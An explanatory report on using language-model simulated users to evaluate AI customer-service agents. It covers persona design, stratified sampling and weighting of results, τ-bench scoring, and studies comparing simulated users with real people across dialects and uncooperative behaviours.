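# Stratified sampling of simulated users for testing AI agents: personas, cooperativeness and scenario difficulty

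## What is a simulated user, and what does it mean to sample a population of them?

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person in conversation with an AI system, so that developers can test the system without recruiting people. The system under test is usually an agent, a language model that talks to the user and can also act through tools, such as a function that looks up an order or cancels a booking. Each test conversation needs a scenario, which consists of the user's situation and goal and the rules and data available to the agent. It also needs a user who behaves in a particular way. People differ in how much information they volunteer and how long they will tolerate questions, and an agent that succeeds with one kind of customer may fail with another. A single success rate therefore depends on which users the evaluator simulated and in what proportions, and reports often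 leave that choice unstated. Stratified sampling, a method from survey statistics, makes the choice explicit. The evaluator divides users and scenarios into groups, tests the agent on each group, and weights the results by how common each group is among the people the agent will serve.

### One goal, two customers

In an invented example, Ana Ruiz has received boots and a belt from a shoe shop, but both are too small and she wants each one size up. The shop's agent can read the order database and call an exchange tool. Its policy requires it to confirm a customer's name and postcode, and to read back any change and get a yes before making it. The policy also allows only one exchange per order, so both items have to go into the same request.

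If Ana is forthcoming, she puts her name, postcode, order number, both items and both new sizes in her first message. The agent looks up the order and reads the changes back. Ana confirms them in her second message, and the agent completes the task with a single tool call.

A curt Ana opens with "Boots don't fit." The agent asks for her name and postcode, gets only the name, and asks again. She has two recent orders, so it asks which one she means, then what size she needs. She writes "one up." The request now looks complete, so a hasty agent reads it back, gets a yes and runs the exchange. Ana then writes "and the belt," but the agent has already used the one exchange the policy allows. Ana said nothing false, and she wanted the same things as the forthcoming Ana. A more careful agent would have asked whether anything else in the order needed changing before it ran the exchange.

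The two conversations have the same scenario but different personas. A persona is the description of how a simulated user should behave, as distinct from what it wants. Commercial testing tools also separate behavior from goals. In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), according to its *User simulation* guide, a developer writes a conversation plan with the user's goals and then attaches a persona. The ready-made "expert" persona offers details unprompted, while the "novice" waits for the agent to ask. The guide also includes a custom "impatient user", instructed to keep replies under ten words and leave out polite phrases. AWS's *User simulation*, the guide to a comparable Amazon tool, has a sample profile with settings for expertise, tone and patience.

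### How τ-bench scores an agent

The best-known benchmark of this kind is τ-bench (the Greek letter tau, for tool, agent and user), which the customer-service AI company Sierra released in June 2024. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. For each task, the simulated user gets a written instruction, hidden from the agent, with a goal and some personal details. The agent gets a policy document, a set of tools and access to a database of orders or reservations, and then talks with the simulated user.

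*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for success. The final state of the database must match the one correct state stored with the task, and the agent's messages must contain whatever information the instruction called for, which a program checks by matching strings. There is no partial credit, and the agent's charm does not affect the grade. With the curt Ana, the hasty agent would exchange the boots but leave the belt unchanged, so the database would differ from the stored state and the conversation would fail.

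An evaluator who adds no persona gets the benchmark's default simulated user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that this default user is much more cooperative than real people.

Language models vary from run to run, so one success may be luck. τ-bench deals with this through a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. Suppose an evaluator runs a task n times and the agent succeeds c times. The estimate for that task is the fraction of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded:

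$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task, its pass^1 is 75%. Only 15 of the 70 possible groups of four attempts contain no failure, so its pass^4 is about 21%. The benchmark score is the average over tasks.

Published scores show why both numbers are useful. Sierra's 2026 post *𝜏-knowledge* reports that frontier models routinely pass 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks on the first attempt. A newer banking domain, where the agent must search 698 documents for the right procedure, was much harder. GPT-5.5, the leading model when Sierra updated its results, had a pass^1 of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6%. If the model had had the same 37.4% chance on every banking task, pass^4 would have been about 2%. The actual figure is ten times that, so the model must have solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never.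 Neither number measures variety among users. Repeating a task changes the simulated user's wording but not the instruction, so if no instruction produces a curt customer, more attempts won't add one.

Sierra has since extended the benchmark twice. In June 2025 it introduced τ²-bench, with tasks in which the agent and user have to coordinate their actions. In March 2026 it introduced τ³-bench, which, according to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, corrected faulty tasks in the older domains and added simulated phone callers whose patience and readiness to interrupt can be adjusted.

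### Simulated users before language models

Researchers built simulated users long before language models could play a customer. The classic design comes from *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007), which used one to generate thousands of practice dialogues for a system that recommended bars, hotels and restaurants. The simulated user had a goal, consisting of constraints (a central bar that serves beer) and requests (its name, address and phone number). It also had an agenda, a stack of things still to say, with the goodbye at the bottom. On each turn the program took one or more items off the top. If the system offered a wine bar, the program put a correction on top so that the user would say it next. The number of items per turn represented the user's initiative, so even this early design could vary how forthcoming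 the user was. After training on these dialogues, the system completed 145 of 160 conversations with real people.

Other groups learned the user's behaviour from recorded conversations, a line of work that *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) traces back to 1997. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) combined the two approaches, using an agenda to decide what the user would say next and a neural network to word it. Agendas are transparent but take expert knowledge of the domain to write, as *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) points out, while learned simulators need plenty of data and are harder to inspect. Language models removed most of that work, since a paragraph of instructions is now enough to create a simulated user. However, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay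 On Task And Still Sound Natural*, found that general-purpose assistants told to act as users mostly convey the whole task but write unnaturally polished messages. Most models trained on real users' messages sound more human but tend to leave out parts of the task. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, returned to the agenda, giving language-model users an explicit stack of pending goals because without one they tended to forget some of their goals.

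### Strata, shares and weights

One set of instructions yields one kind of user, however good the simulator is. To test an agent on a population, the evaluator must first define the target population. This is the set of users and scenarios the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about, such as every conversation the shoe shop's agent will have next quarter. Statistics Canada's *Sampling* defines sampling as selecting a subset of units from that population.

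Simple random sampling gives every unit the same chance of selection. The shop could draw 200 past conversations at random and have simulated users re-enact them. The mix of customers would be roughly right, but rare customers would be rare in the test too. Statistics Canada's textbook chapter *Probability sampling* describes a random sample of 25,000 Canadian high-school students. Only a little over 100 would come from Prince Edward Island, probably too few for a detailed analysis of that province.

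Stratified sampling divides the population into non-overlapping groups, called strata, that together cover everyone, and then draws a separate random sample from each. In an agent test, a stratum is a group of test conversations that share stated properties, such as an uncooperative user and a hard scenario. Sampling each stratum separately lets the evaluator guarantee a usable number of conversations with the uncooperative minority. If conversations within a stratum resemble one another and differ from those in other strata, the overall estimate also becomes more precise for the same number of conversations, provided the evaluator divides them sensibly among the strata.

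Like stratified sampling, quota sampling fixes a number for each group, but it is weaker because whoever does the selecting fills the quota by judgment. A street interviewer who needs 200 women will be tempted to stop the ones who look helpful, and an engineer who needs twenty angry customers will write the twenty that come to mind. Nobody can work out what chance any other angry customer had of being included, so the agent's success rate with those twenty may differ greatly from its success rate with angry customers in general.

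Survey statisticians usually sample from a list of people who already exist, but a simulated user exists only once somebody has written or generated its instructions. The evaluator therefore both defines each stratum and creates its members. Random selection means drawing from a pool of personas and scenarios, and the results apply to real customers only as far as the pool resembles them.

The arithmetic needs three more terms. The population share of a stratum is the fraction of the target population that falls in it. The sampling share is the fraction of test conversations that the evaluator draws from it. The stratum success rate is the fraction of conversations in that stratum in which the agent completes the task. Write $W_h$ for the population share of stratum $h$ and $p_h$ for its success rate. The overall score is the sum, over all strata, of one times the other:

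$$S = \sum_h W_h \, p_h$$

Suppose 80% of the shop's customers are cooperative and 20% are uncooperative, and the agent succeeds with 90% of the cooperative customers and 50% of the uncooperative ones. The overall score is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.82, or 82%.

Now suppose the evaluator runs 100 conversations with each group to measure both well. The agent succeeds in 90 conversations with cooperative users and 50 with uncooperative ones, so its overall success rate is 140 out of 200, or 70%. That is twelve points below the 82% it would get with the real mix of customers, even though its success rate with each group is unchanged. The gap arises because uncooperative users make up half of the test but only a fifth of the customers.

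To correct for differences between the sample and the population, the evaluator multiplies each conversation's result by the analysis weight of its stratum before taking the average. This weight is the stratum's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

| | Cooperative | Uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Population share | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Sampling share | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Analysis weight | 1.6 | 0.4 |
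| Successes in 100 conversations | 90 | 50 |
| Weighted successes | 144 | 20 |

The weighted successes add up to 164 out of 200, which is 82% again. Weighting works here because the test included conversations from both strata. If the evaluator had used only cooperative users, the sampling share of the others would be zero, and calculating their weight would require dividing by zero. The measured success rate would be 90%, and the evaluator would have no way to correct it afterwards.

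The same sum works for pass^k if the evaluator first computes pass^k within each stratum. If every task in a stratum has the same chance of success, pass^4 is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, with cooperative users and 0.5⁴, or about 6%, with uncooperative ones. Weighting these by the population shares gives 54% overall, while equal shares give 36%. Taking the fourth power of the overall 82% would give 45%, which is wrong for both mixes because this calculation treats every conversation as equally likely to succeed.

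A score of this kind therefore describes an agent together with a user population, and changing the users can change the score while the agent stays the same. This happens even without a deliberate change of persona. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the language model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs that varied by about three and a half points, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. They also could not tell whether the newer model was a more capable user or had met the tasks in its training data. Zheng and colleagues' agenda stack also changed an agent's scores. With the same agent and the same large Qwen model playing the user, adding the stack raised the agent's success rate on retail tasks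 from 50.4% to 64.4% but lowered it on airline tasks from 47.2% to 42.4%.

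## Does a benchmark's single default user stand in for real people?

A fixed benchmark such as τ-bench tests an agent on the same 165 tasks every time, with only one kind of simulated user for each task. These are separate limits, so a developer who writes a thousand more retail tasks still learns only how the agent copes with the default user. Adding twenty personas instead would show how the agent copes with other users, but only on the original 165 tasks.

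In symbols, the weighted sum behind an overall score now runs over both scenarios $s$ and user types $u$. That is the score an evaluator wants, on the left. The score a benchmark of $N$ tasks gives is on the right, where 0 stands for the default user:

$$S = \sum_s \sum_u W_{su}\, p_{su} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{bench}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} p_{s0}$$

Some τ-bench instructions include a little about the customer's personality. One describes Yusuf Rossi, who wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat, as detail-oriented. But no task gives the same request to a careless customer, so if the agent fails, nobody can tell whether the exchange or the personality was the problem.

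How well the listed scenarios match real ones depends on the business. Researchers can more easily test whether the default user matches real people, because they can give people the same instructions. Two groups did this in 2026.

### Real people on all 165 tasks

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 US residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant read a τ-bench instruction, played the customer it described in a chat with the agent (GPT-5.2), and then filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, for 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

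They compared people and models along four dimensions of behaviour. The first is communication style. Among people, 29.0% of messages had three words or fewer, against 1.0% for GPT-4o, which also used polite phrases in 49.0% of its messages (people did so in 15.3%). The second is information pattern, or how much a user reveals and how early. UserLM-8B, a model trained to write users' messages, averaged 4.8 identifiers such as order numbers and email addresses per message, against 2.6 for people. The third is clarification, which covers questions and expressions of doubt. GPT-4o hedged twice as often as people, and UserLM-8B less than half as often. The fourth is reaction to errors. People were more accusatory than any simulated user, while GPT-4o tended to change its request politely instead. This last measure is rough because it counts such phrases anywhere in a conversation, not only after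 the agent makes a mistake.

One retail task, in which the customer wants to return an air purifier, illustrates these numbers. When asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered the question in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, later named the refund method without being asked, and finished in three turns.

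The User-Sim Index condenses all this into one number. For each measure, take the simulated users' value $M$ and the human value $H$ and compute

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

Identical values give 100. GPT-4o's politeness gives 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100. Averaging the measures within each dimension produces four scores, D1 to D4. A fifth component concerns outcomes. The researchers sort tasks into groups by difficulty, take the absolute difference between the agent's success rate with simulated users and with people in each group, and average these differences, weighting each group by its number of tasks. They call the result the expected calibration error, or ECE. The sixth component, Eval, measures how closely a language model's survey answers match people's. The index is the plain average:

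$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\left(D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100\,(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}\right)$$

DeepSeek-V3.1 came first, with an average of 76.0 across its six scores (45.1, 86.6, 74.5, 87.6, 87.8 and 74.3). Scoring the groups of people against one another in the same way gave about 93, which is the realistic ceiling.

Success rates make up only a sixth of the index, so a model can rank well while giving a misleading benchmark score. GPT-5.1 scored 70.9, fifth of the 31, with an ECE of 33 points in the paper's main table. (The appendix gives 17 points for the same model, so the outcome errors of individual models need some caution.)

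The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people, and more with most general-purpose models playing the user, up to 77.8%. A developer relying on the simulated user with the highest success rate would expect about 22 failures in every 100 conversations, while people ran into about 36. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". The agent's success rate was below 63.6% with all four models built specially to imitate people, which the researchers attribute to those models' trouble following complicated instructions.

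Even the success rate with human users is based on the benchmark's own database check, and the participants often disagreed with that check. They judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failed to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successful to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Replacing the simulated user with a person therefore closes only part of the gap between τ-bench scores and customer satisfaction.

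### Nine groups of people on eighteen tasks

Seshadri and colleagues covered fewer tasks but a wider range of people. They first ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user, and sorted the tasks into six difficulty levels by number of successes, from zero to five. They picked three tasks from each level and removed names and personality cues from the instructions. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each tried four of the eighteen tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. Each group had about 40 people, except the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers, which had 22.

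By construction, the simulated users' average success rate on these tasks is 50%. In the table, average error is the ECE, in percentage points.

| Participants | Age | Agent success | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| US, Standard American English | 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
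| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 55+ | 33.4% | 20.5 |

The dialect gap is the best supported of these results. Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of Standard American English speakers and 39.4% of African American Vernacular English speakers. The difference remained in a statistical model that adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The study recruited White speakers of the first dialect and Black speakers of the second, so it can't separate dialect from other differences between the two groups. The gap widened to almost 19 points among people over 55, but its exact size is doubtful because that group had only 22 people. Differences between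 countries were not statistically significant.

With US participants as a whole, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, about five points below its 50% rate with simulated users. The averages were close because two opposite errors largely cancelled: simulated users made the hardest tasks look harder than they were and moderate tasks look easier. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded three times in five, it succeeded with only 39.0%. The clearest example is Standard American English speakers. The agent's overall success rate with them was within a point of the simulated rate, but at a typical difficulty level the two rates were 11.7 points apart.

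Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was at fault. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with people. In 62.2% of the failures with people, the person was the cause. A developer who debugs only against simulated users will see many wrong tool calls and relatively few misunderstandings.

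### Which way does the error run?

Both studies found that simulated users were too polite and that the agent's success with them was a poor guide to its success with people. Zhou and colleagues report that simulated users generally inflated the agent's success, while Seshadri and colleagues report a small inflation overall, with errors in both directions. The studies used different agents, participants and selections of tasks, any of which could explain the difference.

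A later reanalysis, *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026), suggests that the model playing the user is another reason. It reused 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study, in which the agent's success rate was 61%. With no persona added, the rate was 70% when GPT-5.4 Mini played the user and 40% when either Llama 3.1 8B or Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout, so an evaluator could have concluded that the benchmark overstates the agent's performance or that it understates it, depending on which model played the user.

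Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, found a similar spread with a newer agent. They kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and tried seven models as the simulated user. The agent's average success ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the user model, and on retail tasks the gap was almost 30 points. Each simulated user ran each task only once, so some of the spread is luck.

Their results also complicate the "easy mode" explanation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that simulated users help the agent partly by volunteering everything at the start. Jain and Sandhu checked whether each simulated user obeyed the benchmark's rules for users, and the most common breach was giving information before the agent asked for it. Conversations with that breach succeeded only 4 points less often, on average, than those without it, and the agent made about one fewer tool call when it succeeded. When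 the user strayed from its goal, the success rate was 51.5 points lower. These results suggest that the error may change sign because a capable model playing the user sticks to its goal more persistently than a person would, which raises the agent's score, while a weak one loses track of the goal, which lowers it.

Part of the pattern Seshadri and colleagues found is probably a statistical artefact. They grouped tasks by the agent's success rate with simulated users over just five runs, and a task with a true success rate of 20% will fail all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The "0%" group therefore contains some tasks that the agent failed by chance, and on these it would score above 0% with people even if they behaved exactly like the simulated users. Rerunning the chosen tasks with simulated users and comparing people with the new results would remove this effect. Chance selection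 explains the moderate tasks less well. The agent averaged about 68% over all retail tasks, so tasks that scored 60% should, if anything, score higher when rerun, but with people they scored only 39%. However, this group contains only three tasks.

### Why no single correction will do

If simulated users inflated every score by ten points, evaluators could subtract ten and carry on. The error would have to be the same everywhere for that to work. Write $b_h$ for the human success rate minus the simulated one at difficulty level $h$. The correction for a whole test is then $\sum_h W_h b_h$, which depends on how common each level is. Using the results for US participants:

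| Tasks in the test | Simulated users | People | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 0% level | 0% | 30.8% | +30.8 |
| Only the 60% level | 60% | 39.0% | −21.0 |
| Half from each of these | 30% | 34.9% | +4.9 |
| All six levels equally | 50% | 45.2% | −4.8 |

The last two rows need corrections of nearly the same size in opposite directions, although the agent, the simulated user and the people are the same in both. Applying the −4.8 correction from a balanced test to a test of mostly hard tasks would therefore make the estimate worse. Multiplying by a fixed factor doesn't work either, because no factor turns 0% into 30.8%. The correction also depends on who the customers are. On the balanced test, it is close to zero for Standard American English speakers and about −11 for African American Vernacular English speakers.

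Comparisons between two systems may be more reliable than absolute scores. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with human help, tried four different models as the simulated human on 60 tasks. GPT-4.1's success rate as the agent ranged from 26.7% to 40.0%, but every agent tested did better with help than alone, whichever model gave it. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) offers some support for using several simulated users. The study trained assistants on conversations with simulated users, then tested them with real people. Testing the assistants with simulated users they had not trained with reproduced the gap that appeared with people. Using several simulated users is an easy precaution, but it won't reveal a fault that all the models share.

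### How good are the human baselines?

The people in both studies were paid role-players, and it isn't clear in which direction that biases the results. Participants can overlook a line of their instructions, but someone returning their own luggage has no instructions to misread, so some of the failures that Seshadri and colleagues attribute to users might never happen in a real shop. But Zhou and colleagues used a language model to screen out conversations with poor role-play, and in a check on 51 conversations, the model rejected 6 of the 40 that one of the researchers had accepted. Such a screen may remove the careless, distracted customers who are hardest to serve. Neither study's participants stood to lose any money if the agent made a mistake.

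Zhou and colleagues covered all 165 tasks but used only three people for each, so the success rate with human users on any one task can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. Seshadri and colleagues collected roughly 75 conversations per task but covered only eighteen tasks, all from one fictional shop. Both studies used tasks from before Sierra fixed the benchmark. If a task's stored answer is wrong, a good agent fails regardless of who the customer is.

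Both agents are also out of date. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and GPT-5.2 has successors. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and five simulated users ranked in roughly the same order of realism as before, but no people talked to that agent. The gap could well be larger or smaller for an agent that copes better with a customer who says "Boots don't fit."

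Customer service may not be typical either. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, had four annotators look at pairs of sessions and pick the one with the real programmer. They chose the simulated one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. That is encouraging, but a simulated user can look human without giving the agent the score it would get with real people. In Kantharuban and Mueller's tests with GPT-5.4 Mini, the agent's success rate was 61% with human users and 70% with simulated users that had no persona. The personas that made simulated users hardest to tell from people lowered it to 39%, much further from the human rate.

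### Why a better model can be a worse user

A stronger model does not always play the customer better. Zhou and colleagues compared models' scores on their index with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between answers. Index scores rose reliably with those ratings only among OpenAI's GPT models. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 73.3 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.9. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.1 and Claude Opus 4 scored 58.4. *UserProxyBench* reports a similar case on telecom tasks, where GPT-4.1-mini followed all the rules for users in 74% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 47%, although the two were about level across all four subject areas.

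The likely cause is that developers train these models to be helpful assistants that are clear, complete and patient, and customers are often none of those things. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained as an assistant was worse at predicting what users write than a 1-billion-parameter one.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this bias inside a model. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on the same 720 conversations once as the user and once as the assistant, then subtracted its average internal activity as the assistant from its average as the user. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space that represents "user". This direction pointed away from most of the twenty assistant-like traits they tested. "Accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative"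 were among the most opposed, though the opposition was modest. Pushing the model along this direction made its requests shorter and more casual.

It also made the model more likely to give up. The researchers showed models 735 real conversations that users had abandoned and asked after each turn whether the user would leave. With no push, Qwen predicted a departure before the final turn in 48% of the conversations, and GPT-5.4 in only 26%. The strongest push raised Qwen's figure to 67%. A simulated user that stays long after a person would have left gives the agent extra chances to succeed. But the push mostly changed whether the model predicted a departure, and hardly improved its timing. In tutoring conversations, the same technique exaggerated the behaviour described in users' profiles and blurred the differences between individuals.

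Another option is to train a model specifically to simulate users, though results so far are mixed. *Flipping the Dialogue* reports that its purpose-built user models imitate users better than GPT-4o does, but on Zhou and colleagues' index one of them, UserLM-8B, scores 61.7 and GPT-4o scores 69.3. Newer attempts look stronger. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained models on 21.2 million examples of what people write next in a conversation, and then on people's own accounts of why they wrote it. Across 23 tests of how well models simulate people, its 9-billion-parameter version scored 65.7 and Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model, scored 64.9.

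The easiest option is to tell the default user to behave more like a person. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks by instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. Polite phrases fell from 44% of messages to 28%, still well above the 11% for people on the same tasks. Expressions of doubt rose from 7%, which was close to the human rate, to 13%, and signs of emotion became rarer. The index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6, and the error in the agent's success rate grew from 18 points to 29.

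## Which differences between users change how well an agent does?

When Zhou and colleagues told the default user to behave more like a person, they changed its disclosure, tone, doubts and temper all at once, so nobody can tell which of these changes moved the agent's score. To find out, an evaluator has to keep the scenario fixed and change one feature of the user. With $p_{su}$ again standing for the agent's success rate in scenario $s$ with user type $u$, and 0 for the default user, the effect of a behaviour $b$ over $N$ scenarios is

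$$\Delta_b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\left(p_{sb} - p_{s0}\right)$$

A negative value means the agent succeeds less often when the user behaves this way. Several groups published similar comparisons in 2025 and 2026. Their results differ for some traits, partly because they simulate users with those traits in different ways.

### From a trait to an instruction

The simplest way to describe a simulated user is with behaviours that are either on or off, such as sending half-finished messages. When a behaviour is on, the program adds an instruction or alters the user's messages. Ordinal traits have several levels, such as low, medium and high impatience or cooperativeness from 1 to 5, with different wording for each level. A continuous trait is a number, usually between 0 and 1, which the program draws at random around a chosen mean so that users of the same type differ.

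A language model can't do much with "patience: 0.22", so systems with continuous traits turn the numbers back into words. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated user a score for each of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The evaluator sets a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each trait. The program then draws a score from the normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(\mu_j, \sigma_j^2)$, raising any score below 0 to 0 and lowering any score above 1 to 1. Each score selects one of five instructions. Agreeableness below 0.2, for instance, produces a "competitive, skeptical, challenging" user.

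An evaluator who wants a difficult population could set mean agreeableness to 0.2. If the standard deviation is 0.1, half the users fall below 0.2 and get the harshest instruction. If the five bands are equally wide, nearly all the others get the next-harshest. Although the evaluator specified a bell curve, almost all users then get one of only two agreeableness instructions.

*A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues at PayPal, 2026) presents the most detailed scheme, which describes each user with 23 dimensions. Six are demographic or practical categories, such as age bracket, jurisdiction and device. Twelve are behavioural traits, such as patience, assertiveness, verbosity and digital literacy. The other five are emotional states: frustration, anxiety, trust, confidence and stress.

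Each behavioural trait starts from a value set by hand for a named profile, such as "error-prone" or "power user". The program adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.08, then classes the result as low (below 0.35), medium, or high (0.70 or above). The simulated user's prompt contains only the sentence for that level. High assertiveness, for example, becomes "Direct, demanding, knows what they want, may be blunt."

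The effect of the noise depends on a trait's base value. A trait that starts at 0.65 has about a 27% chance of ending up in the high bucket, while one that starts at 0.50 has less than a 4% chance of leaving the medium bucket. Overall, the noise moved 14.7% of traits into a different bucket. Khedar and colleagues chose a noise level of 0.08 by trial. At 0.05, 12.4% of opening messages were near-duplicates, compared with 3.1% at 0.08. At 0.15, some users who were meant to be patient snapped in their first message.

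Traits also come in combinations. AgentWorld draws its five scores separately, so any link between them must come from the means the evaluator chooses. The PayPal profiles set related traits together, and seven written rules add a sentence when certain pairs of traits occur. For example, a user with low patience and high assertiveness escalates quickly when blocked.

The emotional states vary with the scenario as well as the profile. A dispute raises frustration by 0.25 and lowers trust by 0.20. This is plausible, but it makes the effects of persona and scenario hard to separate. The "power user" pushed back 23% more often in disputes than at checkout, and we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from the frustration setting and how much from people arguing more in disputes.

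### Four unhelpful habits

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) has the cleanest test of separate user behaviours. It used 157 of τ-bench's 165 tasks, leaving out eight in which the agent should transfer the customer to a human, because agents transferred difficult users far too readily. GPT-4.1-mini played the customer. Each of five agents tried every task four times with a cooperative user and four times with each of four kinds of uncooperative user.

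Extra modules, rather than a line in the prompt, produce each behaviour. To create requests the agent can't fulfil, a model adds three sentences to the user's goal that call for missing tools or options, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no seat selection. For off-topic talk, the program picks a random persona from a public collection, writes a remark that suits it and adds the remark to the user's message. If the agent ignores the remark, the user complains. An impatient user gets angry only after the agent admits a failure, or has all the information and still hasn't finished. Each of these events makes an outburst more likely, and after the first outburst the user stays cynical. For incomplete messages, the program cuts a message off partway or shortens it in the style of real chat logs ("Book train, 2").

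A simulated user who is chatting about holidays might forget to mention the travel date, and the agent would then fail through no fault of its own. To prevent this, the simulator splits the goal into pieces of information and tracks which ones the user has conveyed. If the user tries to leave early, the simulator makes it provide the rest. Another module stops the user from leaving while the agent still has work to do or is waiting for a confirmation. GPT-4o-mini then checks each finished conversation, and the researchers rerun any in which part of the goal is missing. Even when the user showed two behaviours at once, between 93.8% and 99.5% of τ-bench conversations passed this check the first time.

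The agents' success rates on τ-bench, in per cent, were:

| Agent | Cooperative | Impossible requests | Off-topic talk | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5 | 41.7 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.4 | 36.8 | 32.3 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.9 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 24.8 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.8 | 18.5 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 12.0 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
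| Average | 29.7 | 26.7 | 22.7 | 26.8 | 27.8 |

Off-topic talk lowered success rates the most, by seven percentage points on average, and is the only behaviour with a clear effect on every agent. Each figure is based on 628 conversations. If these were independent, a difference between two success rates of around 40% would have a margin of error of about five and a half points. GPT-4.1-mini's losses of 0.4 points from impatience and 0.1 from incomplete messages are therefore indistinguishable from zero, as is Qwen3-30B's apparent gain from incomplete messages.

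Shim and colleagues report that off-topic talk eliminates an average of 29.1% of an agent's successes across all five agents and two benchmarks. This looks much larger than a seven-point drop because it is measured relative to the successes the agent started with. GPT-4.1-nano lost 43% of its τ-bench successes to off-topic talk, but its success rate fell only about five points because it was already low. Percentage points are the useful unit for an overall score that weights each type of user by its share of the population.

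The other benchmark was a set of 89 booking scenarios from MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about restaurants, hotels, taxis and trains. The average losses there were larger: 14.4 points for off-topic talk, 11.5 for incomplete messages, 6.9 for impossible requests and 5.9 for impatience. Incomplete messages did little harm on τ-bench. Shim and colleagues suspect they did more on MultiWOZ because the agent has to look up the tool documentation in their MultiWOZ set-up, while τ-bench puts it all in the agent's instructions. Given a fragment like "Book train, 2", agents on MultiWOZ more often invented parameters that the tools didn't have.

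Other failures were less obvious. Agents apologised much more to impatient users, and each apology used up one of the 30 steps the test allows per conversation. With off-topic users, they more often failed to make a required tool call. GPT-4.1-nano ignored the most remarks, drew the most complaints and often ran out of steps. The researchers found that 30 steps were enough to finish the tasks, but at a company that sets no such limit, some of these failures would probably be long conversations instead.

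Impossible requests differ from the other three behaviours because they add to what the user wants. In this report's terms, they change the scenario as well as the persona. Even a polite, organised customer can ask for something impossible, such as a window seat when the agent can't provide one.

The check on the goal makes the comparison fair to the agent, because every simulated user eventually provides all the information. Real customers don't always do so, and Seshadri and colleagues traced most failed conversations with people to the person. Shim and colleagues' numbers therefore cover only the effect of an awkward manner. Agents would probably do worse with customers who also leave things out.

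### Two habits at once

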